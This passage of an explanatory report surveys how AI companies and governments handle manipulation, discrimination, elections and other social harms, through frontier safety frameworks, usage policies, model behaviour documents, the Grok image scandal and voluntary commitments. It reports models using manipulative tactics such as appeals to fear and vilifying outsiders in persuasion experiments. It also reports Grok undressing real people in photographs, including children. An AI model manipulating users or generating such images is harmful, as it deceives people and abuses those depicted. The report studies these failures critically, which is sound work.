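| Switched sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
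| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 (n.s.) |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.52 | 1.16 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.38 | 1.02 (n.s.) |

Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

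The model affected beliefs far more in finance than in any other domain. In health, 50% of the people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on this topic, possibly because its safety training makes it stiff when discussing health. The health cards also imitated reviews by ordinary users, which may have made them unusually convincing.

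Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and the vilification of outsiders. This model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are rough because it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

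More than tripling the number of manipulative responses made no significant difference to the policy results. Some tactics may have backfired. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that vilified outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to produce more.

That is inconvenient for developers, because it is much easier to test whether a model tries to persuade people (its propensity) than whether it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports attempt rates from August 2025 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus. All four tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but attempt rates don't measure whether anyone would have believed them.

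The efficacy scores have a different weakness, which is that they include influence by good arguments. Some people in the finance study may have changed their minds because the conversation helped them understand the funds. The researchers also couldn't ethically cause real harm, so nobody risked more than a few dollars, which is very different from handing over one's savings. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

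### Has any model reached the threshold?

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the company's threshold for manipulation or come near the alert level below it. Google based that finding on an earlier test with 610 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even when instructed only to help a simulated user decide.

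Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set off no new alerts, according to the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, which also complains that Google gave little detail. Google's discussion of the Gemini 3 Pro results does not mention the score that would trigger an alert, so readers can't tell how close the model came to triggering one. A test on British participants alone is also weak evidence for a model used worldwide, given how much the Indian results differed in the later study.

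### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's list

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The framework describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none under its heading for manipulation. That section is a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

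OpenAI has a point about influence operations, which are easier to catch by monitoring how a model is used than by testing it before release. A propagandist and a charity both want a model that writes well. The propagandist is usually exposed by a network of false accounts, which no test before release can detect. But monitoring is less suited to the danger that Google describes, in which a model changes someone's mind over a long conversation, because a person who has been manipulated is unlikely to report it. The two companies use the same term for different things. Akbulut and colleagues expressly excluded the use of models to write material for influence campaigns, which is central to OpenAI's definition.

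### What earns a social harm a threshold

The difficulty of measuring manipulation explains less of the difference in treatment than it seems to. OpenAI set four risk levels in 2023, when it had little evidence, and set none in 2026, two months after Google had released the materials for its experiments. The lower levels of the old scale now look quite testable. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and than people with an incentive to persuade. This suggests that those models were already more persuasive than the "typical" human of OpenAI's Medium level.

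The law probably explains why manipulation returned to OpenAI's list, since the EU's code of practice names it as a risk to assess. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, a draft of the code had just made testing for disinformation voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. But legal pressure has not so far led OpenAI to state how manipulative a model would have to be for the company to hold it back.

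Whether a company treats manipulation as a severe risk probably depends mostly on how it defines severe harm. Google leaves "severe" undefined, so it can count damage to democracy. In 2023, OpenAI justified its High level by the effect on elections, but its 2025 definition of severe harm covers only casualties and economic damage, so a manipulated election now counts for little.

A company could specify such an outcome. Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 100,000. The rival campaign has a model talk to a million of the leader's supporters. Each person who switches cuts the lead by two votes, so the model would change the result if it converted more than 50,000 of them, or 5%. Researchers could test for that rate.

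The estimate would be rough, because it would have to allow for persuasion that wears off before polling day and for the leader's own chatbots. But Google set a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios even though it also calls its estimates of their harm "highly uncertain".

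## Which company rules cover discrimination, abuse of individuals and effects on public institutions?

Companies handle most of the harms that have no threshold in their frontier safety frameworks through a usage policy, which sets rules for customers, and a behaviour document, which sets rules for the model. Together these two documents cover far more kinds of harm than the frameworks do. But companies mostly enforce usage policies after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

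### What customers may not do

Anthropic has the longest list of prohibitions. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to discriminate by race, religion, caste, disability or other protected attributes, to harass or humiliate people, to make intimate images of someone without consent, or to build tools that produce such images. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, which tracks changes to Anthropic's policy.

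OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on discrimination. They do forbid customers to classify people by social behaviour or personal traits, interfere with people's human rights or exploit their vulnerabilities. A landlord whose AI tool keeps rejecting black applicants might well break one of these rules, but OpenAI would have to argue that the rule applied. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no general ban either, though it prohibits hate speech and harassment.

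Meta's wording is the closest to discrimination law. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids discrimination in employment, credit, housing and other essential services. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, mentions neither discrimination nor elections in its rules.

| Company | Discrimination | Harassment | Intimate images without consent | Elections | High-stakes decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
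| Anthropic | Bans it, with a list of protected attributes | Bans it | Bans them, and tools made to produce them | Bans deception, voter suppression and interference | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure |
| OpenAI | No general ban; bans social scoring and profiling | Bans it | Bans them | Bans campaigning, lobbying and interference | Requires human review |
| Google | No general ban; bans hate speech | Bans it | Bans them | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Requires human supervision if the decision could damage someone's rights |
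| Meta (Llama 3) | Bans it in jobs, credit, housing and essential services | Bans it | No specific ban; bans sexual exploitation | No specific ban; bans disinformation | No specific rule; bans unlicensed professional practice |
| SpaceXSI | No specific ban | No general ban; bans stalking and publishing private details | Bans them, including "nudifying" real people | No specific ban; bans deceptive impersonation | Bans automated decisions |

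The companies differ most on high-stakes decisions. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including credit, hiring, housing, school admissions and asylum. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. The customer can skip the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for partial payments.

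This rule is wider than the one Anthropic had a year earlier. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that, after a revision in 2025, the human oversight requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses. They probably wouldn't have covered an employer who used Claude internally to screen job applications. Under the current text that employer needs a reviewer, though Anthropic doesn't say how much time a meaningful review takes. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each of 2,000 applications would finish in a little over eight hours and probably change very few decisions.

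SpaceXSI appears to have the strictest rule, a flat ban on high-stakes automated decisions. But it lists these decisions among ways to break laws and regulations, so a customer could argue that the ban covers only unlawful ones.

### How companies enforce the rules

Enforcement starts while a model is being trained. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, found that many developers train their models on human feedback partly to make them less likely to give answers that break the policy. When Meta trained Llama 2 this way, it hoped to reduce the same harms that the model's licence prohibits, including defamation and discrimination.

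Once the model is in use, classifiers (smaller models that sort text or images into categories) scan the traffic. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of developers' requests for hate speech, harassment, and sexual or dangerous content, followed by manual checks on projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Anthropic can also block an answer as the model produces it. It tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. This is sensible, because a nurse may ask about poisons in much the same way as someone planning to use one.

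According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users when its staff confirm a violation, and it can restrict their access to its AI products or their entire Google account after repeated violations. Anthropic may warn customers or slow, limit or end their access. OpenAI and Google let customers appeal. Someone harassed by a customer can report the abuse but has no comparable right to a decision. This process is private, except that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI say they report child sexual abuse material to outside authorities.

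Enforcement can work well when the harmful purpose is clear from the request. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked for help editing status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad, which allowed OpenAI to describe a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

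Discrimination is much harder to catch this way. Suppose an employer has a model screen 500 men and 500 women for a job, and the model recommends 60 of the men (12%) and 42 of the women (8.4%). A woman's chance is then 0.7 times a man's. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. But a classifier that checks the 1,000 assessments one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Somebody has to add up the results by group to see the disparity, and the AI company often doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to.

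Customers can download Meta's Llama model and run it on their own computers. Meta can't scan requests or close accounts in those cases, so it depends on people to report violations by email or web form.

OpenAI used to check customers' products in advance, and an "App Review" appears in its changelog for March 2022. In October, it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later, it released ChatGPT. Reviewing every application would have been very slow at the scale that followed, but OpenAI could have kept the review for a few sensitive uses, such as tools that rank tenants.

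Some customers can also get different rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to selected partners and requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Google may make an exception where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government agencies to ask about prohibited uses of Llama. Exceptions make sense for a hospital or a university that studies hate speech. They are more worrying for a police force, because the people most affected by its decisions may never learn that the published rules don't apply.

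### What companies teach their models

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Under the spec, the model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. For example, the model may give an official's office phone number but not a private mobile number.

In September 2025 OpenAI added commitments about its own conduct to the Model Spec. It said its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and promised not to let anyone use them to exclude or manipulate people at scale or to erode participation in civic processes. The Model Spec allows the model to write a persuasive political essay for a general audience but not to tailor a political message to manipulate a particular person or group.

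Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than on rules, and lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh. It also sets a few absolute limits, most of which cover the same dangers as the company's scaling policy, such as weapons capable of mass casualties. One political limit is that Claude must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

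Anthropic justifies this limit by arguing that people who wanted to seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and that some refused. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help, as a conscientious soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process such as an election, whether courts and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

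This comes closer to a rule against political repression than any threshold in the big three companies' frameworks, but it works only if the model can detect the purpose of a request. A police ministry that wanted a profile of every resident could split the work into millions of requests, each matching one name with one address, and none would look like a seizure of power. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a specialised model for a particular customer may follow different rules.

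The two companies use these texts in training in different ways. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI researchers described in 2024, a model first learns from examples in which its written reasoning refers to the relevant safety rules. A second model with access to the rules then scores its answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training material, including conversations in which the document's principles matter, and to rank possible answers. Both methods make the intended behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it.

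A company can keep its behaviour document private, which removes the main outside check. In 2025 journalists obtained internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, as eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* describes. Meta removed the passages after the press asked about them. They probably would not have lasted long in a public document.

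### Elections and political even-handedness

OpenAI restricts political campaigning even when it is honest. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic dropped its blanket bans on political content in 2025, Neowin reported, and now focuses on deception and disruption. It forbids fabricated endorsements, false information about voting, and automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. Both approaches were in place for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

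A school-board candidate who wants a truthful leaflet in 5,000 personalised versions could probably use Claude but not ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, since a reviewer can recognise a campaign message without checking whether it is true. But it also stops a small campaign from getting cheap help with honest work that a rich campaign can pay people to do. Anthropic avoids this problem but has to decide during an election what counts as misleading.

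OpenAI also backed two bills before the midterms, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. One would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The other would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices on the uses and risks of AI.

A chatbot could also influence elections by favouring one side in its ordinary answers, and both companies have tested for this. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, based on faults such as dismissing the user's view, giving the model's own political opinion or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal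 questions led to more biased answers than emotionally charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so a rate of 0.01% would mean 1.8 million such answers a week. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

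Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, for which it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same kind of work from opposite political positions. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued.

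| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic's own model judged the responses, although the company found that other models mostly agreed with its scores. The topics came mainly from American politics. The method measures whether a model treats both sides alike, not whether it is accurate. A model that wrote two equally bad essays would score well, and so might one that treated a well-established fact as an open question. A company could still make a minimum score a condition for release, for example by requiring 90% of pairs to be even-handed. Neither company announced such a condition with its results.

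### Research on jobs

Companies also publish measurements of AI's effects on work without tying them to a decision. For its first Economic Index, in February 2025, Anthropic matched about a million Claude conversations to the US government's list of occupational tasks. It found that people in about 36% of occupations were using AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. In 57% of the conversations the model helped a person with the work, and in 43% it did the work more or less alone. By that September, the model was doing the work more or less alone in 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface.

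OpenAI researchers and academic economists analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to paid work. For GDPval, a test from the same month, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare models' work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations.

These studies are useful, and outsiders could hardly do the ones that require access to private conversations. But usage data can't show who has lost a job. If a firm replaces ten translators with one editor and a model, the data contain only the editor's conversations. Neither company has said what level of job losses would lead it to delay or change a product.

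### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Grok was made by xAI, X's parent company. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of them showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

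The usage policy of xAI (2025), in force since January of that year, already forbade pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children. The rule applied to users, and X first responded through its Safety account, which warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reported that the company dismissed the criticism as media lies when Reuters asked about the images, and that its owner, Elon Musk, responded to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis.

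Blaming users was a weak defence, because the company's own model made the picture and its own platform published it. A usage policy makes most sense when a customer misuses a general-purpose tool out of the company's sight. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the company's role here looks much more like contributing to a harm than being linked to one through a customer.

Regulators moved quickly at first. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer by 9 January. It also reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making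 intimate images of people. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no provisional findings. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts reach pornography. Ofcom can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site. But British law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom might therefore have found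 it harder to pursue a case over the same images from a stand-alone chatbot.

The EU's Digital Services Act already required X, as one of the largest platforms, to identify such risks in advance and reduce them. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

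In August 2026 SpaceXSI's policy explicitly banned "undressing or nudifying real persons". This is clearer than the old wording, which was already clear enough. On 2 December an EU ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent took effect, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much if regulators don't vigorously enforce the existing ones.

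### How the procedure differs from a safety framework

The Grok images fell outside xAI's safety framework. Even a company with a more demanding framework would have handled them through a looser procedure than it uses for biological risks.

| | Frontier safety framework | Usage policy | Behaviour document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold? | Usually a level of model capability | No; a list of prohibited uses | No; principles and some absolute limits |
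| Must the company test before release? | Yes, for the listed risks | The policy sets no such condition | Companies run tests but seldom publish a pass mark |
| Who approves? | At OpenAI, the leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | No named person, even for exceptions | No named person for each release |
| Is there a public report? | Often, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports | Occasional reports on misuse | Some results in system cards (reports published with a model) |

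Anthropic says in its *Voluntary commitments* that it studies and assesses discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it sets no thresholds for them. It also assesses harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework.

Some of the difference is justified. A company can ban a new kind of scam within days, without working out a threat model, and can close one customer's account without withdrawing the model from everyone else. Many of the harms also depend on a customer's product, which may not exist when the company releases the model.

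These reasons don't apply well to Grok, because xAI controlled the whole product. Before release, its staff could have asked Grok to undress 1,000 photographs of consenting adult volunteers and counted how often it complied. The pass mark would have to account for the number of users, because complying with 1% of 2 million such requests would produce 20,000 abusive images. A company could instead set a limit on the estimated number of victims and require a named executive to sign off before the feature goes live.

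Writing such a test for every line of a usage policy would take a lot of work, and the company would often need data from its customers to test for discrimination. But a test for photographs edited to undress people doesn't require a laboratory or classified expertise, so the expense of biological testing doesn't justify leaving this test out.

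## What have governments asked companies to promise, and were the promises kept?

Since 2023, governments have obtained several sets of safety promises from AI companies through persuasion or law. The first set, from July 2023, covered discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Later American texts mostly omit those social harms, while the European Union's code includes them but gives them less weight than weapons. The main study of the 2023 promises found public evidence that companies had kept about half of them.

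### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as part of an effort to protect Americans' "rights and safety". Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

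The companies made eight commitments, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. The first was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The testers had to check whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or control other systems autonomously, and whether it posed societal risks. The seventh was to prioritise research on societal risks, including harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.

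The companies agreed to look for social harms with the same method they used for weapons. But the document set no test result that would stop a release for either kind of harm.

It also had a large loophole because, read literally, it didn't cover models that companies were already selling. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

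### Bletchley and Seoul

Less than four months after the first White House deal, 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England and issued a declaration on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also noted bias and privacy, but as risks "beyond frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). This distinction is odd, since frontier models can leak personal data or mark down job applicants just as older ones can.

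The companies' next promises were divided in the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025, to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The Seoul text repeats the promise to prioritise research on societal risks, but only in a list of good practices and without naming bias or privacy.

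The text doesn't define "severe", so a company could have set a threshold for mass surveillance and still complied. Companies themselves chose the narrow lists of risks in most frontier safety frameworks.

Companies mostly kept the promise to publish. METR counted twelve frameworks in 2025, a respectable number for a voluntary pledge, but at least eight of the twenty signers had none. The record on the promise to stop is worse. Anthropic signed at Seoul, but in February 2026 it gave up its own commitment to stop even if its competitors continued. That isn't clearly a breach, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, but the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do.

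### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as to public health, safety and public security.

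The code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each of these risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such tiers for manipulation.

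Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Examples in an appendix include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and intimate images made without consent. But each company decides whether its model poses such a risk.

The developer of the model described earlier, which can build a profile of every resident of a country, would first consider privacy as a possible source of systemic risk. It would then have to judge whether the danger came specifically from the abilities of the most capable models, and whether it could have a significant impact across the EU. If both were true, the developer would write scenarios, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, as it must for biological weapons in any case. Otherwise, it could stop after reporting to the EU's AI Office how it had looked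 for such risks.

Even so, the EU code gives civil liberties a more formal place than any of the American texts. The AI Act also backs it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties under the Act. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both companies must still comply with the Act.

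### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

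These routes exclude most harms to civil liberties, however many people suffer them. Suppose a police force used a model to choose whom to detain, and 60 of the detainees died in custody. The deaths would exceed California's threshold, but the case wouldn't count, because officers made the arrests and the model neither helped with a weapon nor escaped anyone's control. California's definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a legal federal surveillance programme even if the programme led to a catastrophe.

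New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold for harm than California's. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A chemical attack that injured 75 people would have met California's definition but not New York's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended law set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

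New York, like California, left discrimination and privacy out of its definition.

### The White House accord of September 2026

News reports use two names for the one-page document that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

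Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of controls, none of which mentions privacy, discrimination or civil liberties. Companies are to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.

The words "areas like" leave the list open, so a company could choose whether to include surveillance in its own controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

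The accord says the controls should give the public confidence that the technology "is operating as intended". This is a sensible test for technical risks, such as a model escaping or hacking a hospital, but it can miss harms to civil liberties. A model that helps a security service by correctly identifying every face at a demonstration is operating as intended, so an auditor who applied the test strictly would not flag it.

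Critics have also attacked the wording. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky, who pointed out that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who used to negotiate binding security agreements for the US government objects that the signers only "believe" that companies "should" adopt the controls. This is slightly unfair, since the text that Republic World quotes ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the writer is right that the accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

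The accord names no agency to supervise the companies. Asked about misuse, President Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has brought many of the federal government's privacy cases against technology companies.

It is too early to say whether the signers will keep these promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that they have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and find outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to put the controls and review committees in place. Nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

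Another American arrangement cannot be compared with the rest because in August 2026 the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had helped draft them in confidential talks that began with a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed. The principles have no enforcement mechanism and no reporting requirement.

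The ten points that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with King Charles III are broader than the White House accord. According to the summary in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), they include prudence with the most advanced systems, checks on power, honesty and transparency by design, a fair division of benefits and burdens, and wider access to work and education. None of the ten, as Infobae summarises them, is specifically about privacy or discrimination.

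The principles address state power in a way no other text here does. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another, Freedom Bunker reports, is that people must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or liberty, and must do more than sign off ceremonially. This would matter a great deal if a court or an army followed it. But it doesn't cover what happens before the decision. A police force could have a model watch a whole city for a year and still comply, as long as an officer genuinely decided whom to arrest.

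The drafters want countries to agree on red lines for the worst technical dangers: biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and attacks on critical systems.

| Text | Technical risks | Social harms and civil liberties | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems | Red-teaming for societal risks; research on bias and privacy | No penalty |
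| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks, which each company defines | Research on societal risks, in general terms | No penalty |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Manipulation always; privacy, discrimination and other rights if the company finds a systemic risk | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, by three routes | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
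| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | At first, 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage; later closer to California's law | None required | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord (2026) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended hacking | None in its four layers | No penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Prudence at the frontier; international red lines | Human decisions on liberty, conviction and care; fair sharing of benefits | No penalty |

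### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues examined all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the pledge's own words. For the promise on societal risks, they checked whether each company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse), advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

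Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the others.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four.

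| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share information with government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

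A company got the red-teaming point only if its testing covered every risk on the list. One that tested thoroughly for discrimination but never for radiological weapons would have failed, as would one that did the reverse. The result therefore doesn't show that companies tested for weapons and ignored bias.

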